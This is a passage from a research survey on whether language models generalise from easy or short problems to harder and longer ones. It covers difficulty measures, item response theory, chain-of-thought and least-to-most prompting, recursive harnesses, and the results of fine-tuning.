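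Zhou and colleagues then added distracting facts, which look relevant because they refer to quantities in the real problem but aren't needed to solve it. A model's overall score is the sum of its accuracies at each number of operations, until accuracy drops below 5%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3,606 without distractions, 935 when they lengthened the prompt to about 8,000 tokens, and 314 at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower without distractions, at 2,842, but higher on the longer prompts, at 1,182 and 813. Which model did better therefore depended on whether the problems were made harder with more operations alone or with irrelevant facts as well. Because the distractions also made the prompts longer, we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from confusion and how much from length.

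### Broad tasks and deep tasks

The measures so far describe single problems. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) adds breadth, the number of different problems of a given size that a family of problems contains. Width in MathGAP, by contrast, is the number of facts in one problem. In the title, the round boule stands for broad, shallow tasks and the baguette for narrow, deep ones.

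Their dataset contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Each comes with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false. They measure depth by counting the different positions reached in the proof, including those in failed attempts before the search turns back, so depth reflects how much searching the solver does. They prefer this to the length of the shortest proof because a solver does not know the shortest proof at the start. A solution can be short and still hard to find, which may partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further in the Tower of Hanoi than in river-crossing puzzles.

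The researchers fine-tuned one set of models to write out the proof before judging a statement, and another set to give only the verdict. They trained both sets on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Two of the four families of statements were broad, one containing every kind of statement and the other only those built from "if … then". The two narrow families were checks on whether a claim appears in a list of alternatives, and puzzles about fitting pigeons into too few holes. The pigeon puzzles were by far the deepest, since their proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

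Writing out the proof helped on the broad families of problems, especially in larger models, but hurt on the narrow ones. On the pigeon puzzles, models that gave only a verdict scored up to 50 percentage points higher. The proof-writing models generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often kept writing without reaching a verdict.

The same pattern appeared in a much simpler task, where a tiny network had to determine whether one symbol comes before another in one of several separate chains. As the number of chains grew, a network that output only the answer got worse on pairs further apart than those in training, but a network that first listed the symbols in the chain did not.

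These models learned from fixed, formal proofs, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models that develop their own chains of thought through reinforcement learning. But it shows that general conclusions drawn from one puzzle can be misleading. An experimenter who used only the pigeon puzzles would have concluded that written steps harm length generalisation, the opposite of what the broad families showed.

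### Human levels and models' records

Most collections of real problems come without graphs or proof trees, so researchers often rely on human judgements of difficulty, such as school grades or the five levels of MATH. Cabrera and colleagues call grade labels largely subjective, partly because education systems differ. A problem that people find hard may also be easy for a model, or the reverse.

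The alternative is to infer difficulty from the answers of many models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats the models as students taking an exam. It assigns each model j an ability, θ_j, and each problem i a difficulty, β_i, on the same scale. In the simplest version, which has one parameter per problem, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

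If the model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1 and falls to 12% if it is lower by 2. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that the share of models that fail a problem is not enough to judge its difficulty, because it ignores how capable those models are. Suppose problems A and B have the same failure rate, but only strong models tried A and only weak ones tried B. A is the harder problem, and the one-parameter formula allows for this. If every model has tried every problem, the formula ranks the problems in the same order as their failure rates, but it also places problems and models on a common scale.

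*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, by Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues, applied this method to existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that collected benchmark scores for models. The data covered six benchmarks, with answers from more than 4,300 models for each, including 5,870 models on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. The team fitted the formula to each benchmark separately and divided the ranked questions into ten equal bands.

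Answers from a random quarter of the models produced almost the same ranking as answers from the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Accuracy also fell from the easiest band to the hardest for newer models from the Qwen3 family, whose answers were not used in the ranking.

Kordi and colleagues also tried more elaborate formulas, with extra parameters for things such as lucky guesses. One of these gave mid-scale difficulty scores to questions that no model could answer, so they kept the simple version. *RIDE* (2025) made the same choice after hiding a fifth of the models' answers and testing how well each formula predicted them. The one-parameter formula did slightly better than the three-parameter one and clearly better than the two-parameter one.

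The resulting difficulties mostly had little to do with human measures:

| Benchmark | Human measure | Rank correlation with model-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects) | Length of answer | −0.28 |

A question's grade level and its difficulty band can differ widely. One question for third-graders (about eight years old) asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest band, and large models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families got it wrong. A question for eighth-graders about the harm done by dams fell in the easiest band.

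The figure of −0.08 covers only level-5 problems from MATH, because the leaderboard used no others. The number of steps did not predict difficulty among these hardest problems, but we cannot infer from this whether level 5 is harder than level 1. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared all five levels on 500 problems from MATH. The median model-based difficulty generally rose with the human-assigned level, with exceptions such as level-1 geometry, and difficulty varied more at higher levels. Human-assigned levels therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to the difficulty of large groups of competition problems but a poor guide to the difficulty of a single problem.

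Models' own judgements of difficulty also differ from people's. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions are for students had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human rankings, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with each other than with the human rankings. Yet *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that researchers could predict human difficulty ratings from the internal activity of 60 models, and more accurately than ratings derived from models. These networks evidently contain information about what people find hard, even though it does not determine which problems they fail.

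### Studies that divide problems by human level

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on third-grade questions and tests it on eighth-grade ones. If many of the eighth-grade questions are easy for models, a high score may come mostly from those. The experiment would then appear to show easy-to-hard generalisation while testing little of it. Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies may have overestimated such generalisation partly for this reason, and they found less of it in their own training experiments, which used the model-based bands.

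This criticism does not apply equally to all the earlier work. Hase and colleagues used model-based measures alongside human ones. In their 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues divided MATH by its five human-assigned difficulty levels, which do follow model-based difficulty on average when all five are included.

A model-based ranking shows which questions models fail, but not why they fail them. It can also rank a question as hard because the official answer is wrong, although Kordi and colleagues found only five such errors in the hardest band of GSM8K, less than 4% of it. The ranking can also go out of date as models improve. In *RIDE*, rewording problems in ways that should not have made them harder for people still lowered models' accuracy, so such a ranking may partly measure sensitivity to phrasing.

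The better measure of difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. To test whether a model can go beyond what it could already do, an experimenter needs problems that are hard for that model, regardless of how hard people find them. In scalable oversight, the limit is human ability, so it makes sense to divide problems by how hard people find them, even if some of the "hard" ones are easy for the model.

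## Do worked examples and decomposition let a model solve harder problems than it was shown?

In two 2022 papers, a Google research group tried to get language models to solve problems harder than their examples by prompting alone. In both, the group put worked solutions to easy problems in the prompt, then tested the model on longer problems.

### Written steps on longer puzzles

Wei and colleagues wrote exemplars with two-word names for the last-letter puzzle and two people for the coin puzzle, then tested models on versions with three and four. When the exemplars gave only answers, the models failed the longer versions of both puzzles. When the exemplars included a chain of thought, the results depended on the size of the model. These are the last-letter scores of PaLM, a Google model:

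| Parameters | Three-word names | Four-word names |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 62 billion | 59.6% | 13.4% |
| 540 billion | 94.8% | 63.0% |

The largest model got almost every two-word name right, so it could do the task at the length it was shown. On longer names, its accuracy fell faster than length alone would explain. If every word carried the same risk of error, a model with 94.8% accuracy on three words would get about 93% on four. Larger models also did better with written steps on the coin puzzle, though they did less well on long versions than on short ones.

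The steps helped only when they came before the answer. LaMDA scored 77.5% on two-word names when the exemplars gave the steps first and 0% when they gave the answer first. The model was apparently using the letters it had just written down to produce its answer.

Results also depended on who wrote the prompt. Three of the researchers independently wrote steps for the same coin-flip exemplars. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Two researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A low score in a prompting experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since the model might have succeeded with a different prompt.

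### Least-to-most prompting, step by step

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for problems harder than the examples in the prompt. The name comes from educational psychology, where it refers to a graded series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. In the first stage, a prompt shows the model how to break a problem into easier ones. In the second, another prompt shows it how to solve each easier problem using the answers it already has.

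For the last-letter task, the first prompt contains one example, which splits "think, machine, learning" into lists that grow by one word at a time. The second prompt contains two solved examples. One takes the last letters of "think" and "machine" and joins them to make "ke". The other starts with "ke", the answer for "think, machine", and adds the last letter of "learning" to make "keg".

Suppose the new list is "worm, jackson, widow, car". The model first splits it into growing lists. The experimenters' script then calls the model once for each list of two or more words, and adds every answer to the prompt for the next call:

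| Call | List | Earlier answer in the prompt | Letters to find | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worm, jackson | None | m, n | mn |
| 2 | worm, jackson, widow | mn | w | mnw |
| 3 | worm, jackson, widow, car | mnw | r | mnwr |

A twelve-word list needs eleven calls, but after the first call each of them only has to add one letter to an existing string.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt with the same two lists, in which the three-word example starts from scratch. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. With exemplars that gave only answers, it failed every list. The other two prompts gave these results:

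| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

If the chance of error were the same for every word, we would expect twelve-word accuracy of about 60% for chain of thought and 83% for least-to-most, based on their four-word scores. Both methods did worse than that, but least-to-most came much closer. The extra text in its prompts does not explain the advantage, because a chain-of-thought prompt with eight exemplars was more than four times as long as the least-to-most prompt and reached only 38.4% on twelve words.

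Zhou and colleagues also examined 20 failures on twelve-word lists. In 19 of them the model joined the letters incorrectly, such as by adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte" again. It misidentified a last letter only once. On four-word lists, 7 of 20 failures involved a different error, in which the model treated the first two words as if it already had an answer for the first. For example, it turned "upper, unexpectedly" into "ery" instead of "ry". These errors disappeared from the sample when the prompt had four exemplars instead of two. Most of the remaining failures look like copying slips by a model that was following the right procedure.

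### Easy and hard problems to split

Least-to-most prompting did even better on the long commands in SCAN, solving 99.7% of them. Its first prompt had eight examples of splitting commands. For instance, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The second prompt had 14 examples of translating short commands into actions. Chain of thought, with the same 14 translations but no splitting, solved 16.2% of the long commands, and prompting with answers alone solved 16.7%.

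Two features of the set-up made the task easier. The 14 translations cover the meaning of everything in the SCAN language, so the model never had to work out an unfamiliar word. The model also wrote its answers in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded, so it did not have to write out 48 actions and stop at the right one. But the shorthand cannot explain the gap between the methods, because chain of thought used it too. The 13 failures came from misapplying "twice" or "thrice" after "around", or from reading "after" as "and", which puts the actions in the wrong order.

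On GSM8K the benefit was much smaller. Each prompt had one worked example, a two-step problem in which Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The least-to-most version first lists the questions to answer (how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together?) and then answers them in the same response. The chain-of-thought version leaves out the list of questions.

| Steps in the problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | All |
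|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.7% | 67.3% | 59.4% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Least-to-most | 74.5% | 68.9% | 59.7% | 45.2% | 62.4% |

With either prompt, the model solved a fair number of problems with five or more steps after seeing a single two-step example. Splitting the problem made a clear difference only on these longest problems. Without the same model's score after seeing five-step examples, we can't tell how much of the decline on longer problems comes from the easy example and how much from the problems being harder.

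Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition for it. They also report that a prompt for splitting mathematics problems does not help with other kinds of questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Most problems in DROP, a set of questions about numbers in written passages, are trivial to split, and least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought on them by 8 to 14 percentage points. The method seems to work very well when the decomposition is obvious or the prompt supplies it, and to add little when finding the decomposition is the main difficulty.

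### How much of the method was in the prompt?

Together, the two solved examples for last letters amount to a complete definition of the task:

f(w₁, w₂) = last(w₁) + last(w₂)

f(w₁, …, wₙ) = f(w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) + last(wₙ)

Here "+" means joining letters. The first line is a base case, which gives the answer for the shortest list. The second is a recursive step, which turns the answer for any list into the answer for a list one word longer. A programmer could handle a list of any length with just these two lines. The script made the calls in order and stopped at the end, so the model, unlike Lake and Baroni's networks, never had to keep track of its place or decide when to stop.

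The results depended on the model as well as the prompt. The model still had to split the list, recognise which of the two rules applied, find the last letter and copy a string that grew with every call. It learned the splitting from short examples and did it perfectly on lists of up to twelve words, the longest that Zhou and colleagues tried. With the same four-exemplar prompt and script, code-davinci-002 solved 96.0% of four-word lists and 76.6% of twelve-word lists, while code-davinci-001, an older version of GPT-3, solved 19.6% and 0.1%, so the difference must lie in the models.

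Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, achieved the generalisation without a script. Their prompt describes a few basic skills, such as finding the last letter of a word, then gives a couple of short worked examples with each step labelled by the skill it uses. The model answers in a single response, so it has to track its own position in the list. ChatGPT solved 100% of twelve-word lists this way, compared with 72.5% using chain of thought. It also scored 100% when the researchers had ChatGPT identify the skills itself from examples.

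Their exemplars still show much of the method. The solution lists the letters so far after each word, much as least-to-most prompting carries each answer forward. Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them on a different task, choosing numbers with the largest sum when no two may be neighbours. Accuracy on eight numbers was 98% with the full prompt, 94% without the descriptions of the skills and 82% when the steps no longer named the skills. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 72%. The way the steps were written therefore mattered more than the descriptions of the skills, which a capable model probably already had.

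### The case against learning from examples

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that worked examples help a model only when they are very similar to the new problem, because the model matches patterns between the two instead of learning a general procedure. They reason that a model that had learned the procedure should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same kind, and that a general prompt should work on all the problems it covers.

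The main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks. In its simplest form, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to add blocks in the order the goal gives. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of these problems without examples and 59.3% with a prompt written for this kind of stacking, but its accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew. With a prompt that explained how to check each action in any planning problem, it solved only 6.9%.

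The researchers stress the human labour this requires, since somebody has to write a new prompt for every narrow class of problem. But general prompts did somewhat better in their tests than this suggests. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with a prompt that covers every Blocksworld problem by having the model take all the stacks apart and rebuild them. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with the same prompt, compared with 24.5% with the narrow stacking prompt.

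Stechly and colleagues also extended the puzzles that Wei and colleagues had used, testing GPT-4-Turbo. On coin flips, using the original prompt, the model was perfect up to four steps and stayed above 90% accuracy until about 30. It solved 51.1% of last-letter puzzles on lists of one to 20 words, with accuracy dropping as the lists grew. The wrong answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. When the task changed to joining the last vowels of the words, accuracy fell to 27.0%.

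In a third task, the model had to simplify nested sums in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. Such sums have only 118 possible single steps, and all five models tested got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long sums. Stechly and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors cannot be the cause, and that the model must have failed to learn the procedure from the examples.

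Accumulating errors could still be the cause if the error rate rises with length. A model that can work out 3 + 4 in isolation may still go wrong inside a long expression, where it also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly. The errors that Zhou and colleagues found were of this kind, with the model getting the last letter right but the string wrong. Sinha and colleagues later showed that accuracy per step can fall as a task goes on, even when a model is almost perfect on the first step.

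Other figures in the same paper support the objection better. GPT-4-Turbo solved 52.5% of the last-letter puzzles when the prompt had no examples, only an instruction to think step by step. This was slightly more than with worked examples. With examples whose reasoning was deliberately incorrect, it solved 48.2%. The model had evidently learned almost nothing about this task from the correct examples. It must have already learned some method in training, one that became unreliable on long lists. But in one version of the arithmetic task, where the prompt also stated that every intermediate result has a single digit, worked examples raised accuracy from 42.8% to 69.3%.

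*Skills-in-Context* appeared the year before this objection, but its perfect score on twelve-word lists is hard to reconcile with the claim that examples improve only the style of an answer. The score is weaker evidence against the complaint about labour, since a person still designed the prompt format. A later paper, *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), supports the objection on planning. In the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, models given chain-of-thought examples often copied their style but got the answer wrong. Solving the game usually requires trying several combinations and backing out of the bad ones, which a single worked solution does not demonstrate.

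All the models in these experiments predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which write out their steps without needing examples. Stechly and colleagues also tested only ordinary chains of thought, not least-to-most prompting.

### Software that keeps each call familiar

The idea behind least-to-most prompting has since moved from the prompt into the harness, the software that controls what text the model receives at each call and what happens to the output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes least-to-most prompting as an early harness and studies a more flexible one, the Recursive Language Model.

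A conventional harness appends each new step to one growing text, and the model reads all of it before acting. A long task therefore produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A Recursive Language Model stores the long text outside the model, as a variable in a Python program. The main model writes code to inspect and split the text, and the code can send pieces to fresh calls of a language model. The answers return to the program as data. To label thousands of short passages and count the labels, for example, the main model can write a loop that sends out the passages in batches. A text eight times as long only needs more batches.

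Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution" because each one looks like something the model can already handle, even when the whole task does not. The model need not have trained on similar inputs, as long as it can respond to them sensibly. This makes it partly true by definition that a task made of such calls goes well. The substantive question is whether a model can learn to break up unfamiliar tasks in this way.

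The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six long-text tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the text grew from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. In another, it grew from at most 64,000 tokens to between 2 and 4 million, and the number of items to find rose from two to eight. They trained the model both alone and inside the Recursive Language Model harness. The model trained alone often scored higher on the short training tasks but gained less on the long ones. Inside the harness, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short tasks.

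The comparison somewhat disadvantages the bare model, which had to process the whole text at once. Some texts were longer than it was built to handle, so the researchers extended its input limit with a technical adjustment. Its worse performance may therefore partly reflect difficulty reading very long inputs, regardless of what it had learned about the task.

The model succeeded in two different ways. On some tasks it learned to write a short program that solved the problem. A harness that could run code but not make further model calls also did well on these tasks, so the generalisation came from ordinary code. Other tasks needed judgements about meaning that no simple program could make, so the further calls were essential. Where the researchers could check them, these calls were about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones, which is the best evidence for the explanation that the model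 succeeds because the individual calls are familiar.

These are long-document tasks, and the paper does not test symbol puzzles. Training on them carried over only weakly to tasks with a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters averaged 46.1 in the harness before training on the short tasks and 48.5 afterwards.

### Testing a model or testing a system

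Scores from a Recursive Language Model, or from least-to-most prompting with a script, measure the model and harness together. To find out what the network itself contributes, an experimenter also needs the model's score without the harness, and preferably the scores of several models in the same harness.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of these comparisons. Before any extra training, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 22.6 on the eight harder benchmarks by itself and 15.3 in the harness. The newer model averaged 30.5 by itself and 46.1 in the harness. Because the same software lowered one model's average and raised the other's, the newer model must have made better use of the chance to divide up the work.

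These results again raise the question of how much the prompter contributes. The harness includes instructions to "act as an orchestrator, not a solver" and advice on how to divide up work. When the researchers removed most of this advice and repeated the training, the results were similar on five of the six tasks, but on the other the model learned a solution that did not extend to longer texts. Their best system, which averaged 58.5, needed more help. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, studied examples of each type of benchmark task, proposed a program for solving it and built artificial practice tasks that the same program would solve. The researchers then fine-tuned the newer Qwen model on solutions that followed those programs. Another AI model therefore did much of the work that Stechly and colleagues attributed to human prompt writers.

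A final experiment joined four tasks into a chain, with each task available only after the system solved the one before. The best system solved 97.5% of these tasks individually, so it would have completed about 90% of the chains if its errors were independent. It completed 55.2%, because it worked through all four tasks in one growing record. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system lowered the figure to 47.2%, while fine-tuning on examples of such handovers raised it to 77.5%. The harness had allowed handovers from the start, but the model needed training to use them well.

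## Does supervised training on easy problems carry over to harder ones?

In 2022 Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning taught models to solve longer problems less well than a few exemplars in a prompt did, even though fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. They fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity and on the version of variable assignment in which almost every line affects the answer. The models had to answer without writing any steps.

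| Task | Lengths in training | Lengths in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 to 21 digits | 3 to 40 digits |
| Variable assignment | 3 to 8 lines | 3 to 19 lines |

All four models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer problems. The largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest but did little better on these.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on programs with shuffled lines. Nobody can run such a program, so this model could use only rough clues, such as which operations appear. On programs longer than those in training, the models trained on intact programs did no better than the one trained on shuffled programs.

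### The counting shortcut

A longer string of random digits usually contains more 1s, so the parity test increased length and the number of 1s together. Anil and colleagues separated the two by fixing every string at 30 digits and varying only the number of 1s. They trained a model on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested it on strings with 1 to 30. Its accuracy was perfect inside the training range and, on average, no better than guessing outside it. When a string had far more 1s than 0s, or far fewer, the model tended to give the same answer regardless of the exact number of 1s.

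The model had probably learned to count all the 1s at once and match each total with an answer (10 is even, 11 is odd, and so on up to 20). That list does not include 21. A learner that reads from left to right and updates a running answer needs no list, but transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, process every part of the input in parallel, which makes totals easy to compute. The shortcut gave the right answer on every training example, so training did nothing to discourage it.

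Accuracy at the training lengths is weak evidence of which method a model has learned. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with different training settings, such as the size of each parameter update. The resulting models had similar accuracy at the training lengths but very different accuracy at longer ones.

The model also tended to use parallel methods for variable assignment. On a more varied set of programs, accuracy depended more on dependency depth than on the number of lines. The model performed well on programs longer than any in training if their dependency depth was within the training range.

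### Steps in training and steps in the prompt

Anil and colleagues found that models still failed on long strings after being fine-tuned to write the running parity after each digit (1 if the count of 1s so far is odd, 0 if it is even). For example, 1 1 0 1 1 produces the steps 1 0 0 1 0. Writing these steps should remove the need to count, because each one requires only the previous step and the next digit.

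The models might have failed because they had never practised reading digits so far away, or because they had learned to stop too early. The researchers tested both explanations by adding filler symbols, which gave every problem the same total length and kept the next digit at a familiar distance. This helped, but the models still made mistakes on strings longer than those in training. Some of these mistakes came in the first few steps, which the models had performed correctly on shorter strings, so accumulated errors can't explain them.

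The main cause was distraction by the other symbols. When the researchers hid every digit except the next one and every step except the last, length generalisation became perfect. Hiding the irrelevant digits helped more than hiding the old steps. This intervention explains the failure more than it fixes it, because it finds the right digit for the model.

Including worked steps in the prompt was much more effective. Anil and colleagues gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short worked examples of the coin-flip version of parity. The model could then write out solutions in the same format to problems with as many as 20 people, with accuracy well above chance. They suggest that a large pretrained model can already continue a pattern for as long as a problem requires, so it only has to fill in the right state at each step.

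The wording may have helped too. Each person in the puzzle had a name and a number, which the model could use to keep track of its position, whereas a string of 0s and 1s has no labels. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the coin-flip version without exemplars improved accuracy on shorter puzzles and lowered it on the longest ones. Fine-tuning with exemplars in every prompt improved accuracy on both.

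This combination gave no such advantage on variable assignment, which the model did poorly before fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can strengthen length generalisation a model already has, but that a skill learned from scratch during fine-tuning remains limited to the training lengths. They tested this idea once, using a coin-flip format that the model handled badly from the start, and fine-tuning with exemplars failed on long puzzles in that format too.

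### Word problems with known training data

It is hard to test that proposal on a model whose pretraining text is unknown. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the difficulty by training networks from scratch on iGSM, an unlimited supply of generated problems modelled on GSM8K. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a short example, reworded here:

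Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept and the numbers stay small. There are 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, and so 21 glands per manatee. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, so the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The solution takes five operations, including writing down the 18 and copying the 21. The walruses are irrelevant, and the solver must already know that ilea and glands are organs.

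Ye and colleagues trained networks the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on such problems with worked solutions. They trained one set of networks on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with 20 to 23. They trained another on problems with up to 21 and tested it on problems with 28 to 32. The tests used only solution structures that had been kept out of training. Accuracy was about 99% at the training difficulty and fell to around 80% on the hardest problems. These networks were not pretrained, so their training data certainly contained no solutions as long as those in the harder tests.

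Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 15 operations in training, and found a steeper decline:

| Operations in the problem | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on worked solutions | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| Trained on answers alone | 24.7% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the network trained on answers alone had almost no ability to solve long problems. Training on written steps gave the network that ability, although it had not done so for parity. One possible reason for the difference is that every quantity in iGSM has its own name, so the network can look it up by name instead of by position.

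Even with the steps, accuracy fell much faster than length alone would explain. If each operation had been as error-prone as in 15-operation problems, the network would have solved about 98% of the 23-operation problems. Its steps also became less reliable than its answers. It gave both a correct answer and a valid derivation for only 39.7% of the 23-operation problems.

Ye and colleagues conclude that their networks learned to reason and to plan, partly because the solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation. Puduppully and colleagues doubt that this shows planning. In training, the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain, so a network that simply worked towards the end of the chain would look as if it were choosing what to calculate. When they asked about a different quantity in 20-operation problems, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary calculations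 rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra calculations led towards the quantity at the end. But 3.7% is still small, so the network usually adjusted to the new question.

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the problems are "extremely unnatural" and that the claims go too far. The sentences are odd, and Ye and colleagues themselves avoid applying their findings directly to models like GPT-4. But the artificial language matters less for the narrower question of whether supervised training can carry over to longer problems at all. It can carry over to problems about 50% longer than those in training, though accuracy clearly drops.

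### Easy examples for pretrained models

Pretrained models gave a more optimistic result in experiments by Hase and colleagues. They gave Llama-2-70b, a Meta model from 2023, eight or ten easy examples in a prompt and compared its accuracy on hard questions with what it achieved after the same number of hard examples. The table shows the supervision gap recovered, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered |
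|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| Trivia that combines several facts | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The overall finding that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap is well supported for school science but much less certain for the two tasks in which "harder" means more steps of reasoning. The interval for GSM8K runs from 19% to 139%, and the one for trivia includes zero. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 160 examples instead of prompting it, the share of the gap recovered stayed within the same range on the first three tasks but appeared to be lower on GSM8K.

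The benefit also shrank as the examples became easier. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

These percentages don't account for labels being more reliable on easy data. Hase and colleagues simulated this difference by adding wrong labels to the training data for the college questions, with twice the error rate for hard examples. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on hard examples did.

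### Writing solutions and judging them

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on competition mathematics. They fine-tuned Llemma, a family of models specialised in mathematics, on solutions to MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 or from all five levels. These are the scores when each model wrote one solution per problem:

| Model and source of solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
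|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The 500 test problems came from all five levels, and nearly half were from levels 1 to 3, so the drop on hard problems alone could be larger.

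The researchers' main idea was that the ability to judge solutions might carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. Even if a level-5 solution depends on an unfamiliar trick, many of its steps are ordinary algebra that a model can check one at a time. So they trained a second model, called a reward model, to score solutions, using only problems from levels 1 to 3. The first model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by a vote in which each solution was weighted by its score from the reward model.

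Voting weighted by the judge consistently beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was greater on hard problems. The best system, which used 34-billion-parameter models and 1,024 solutions per problem, reached 52.5%. With writers of the same size trained on easy problems, a simple majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. In programming, the larger judge was trained on introductory exercises and then picked the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem, which raised the share that passed every test from 3.3% to 10.7%.

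Sun and colleagues conclude from these results that judges generalise from easy to hard problems better than writers do. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a judge has more room to help on hard problems, where the writer is more often wrong, and can only pick out a correct answer that the writer has already produced. The judge's scores helped less when the researchers used them as rewards to train the writer by reinforcement learning. The smaller writer's overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. On levels 4 and 5, however, it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of about three problems.

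### Why the studies disagree

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one of ten difficulty bands at a time, then measured the change in accuracy on every other band.

Most of the improvement was in neighbouring difficulty bands. On MMLU-Pro, the set of academic questions, training a Qwen model on the easiest band helped with other easy questions, but the benefit was largely gone by the middle of the scale. When the gap between training and test difficulty was larger, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. Results also varied by benchmark. Training on school science questions had almost no effect, while training on GSM8K helped the Qwen models moderately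 across bands but mostly failed to help the Llama models.

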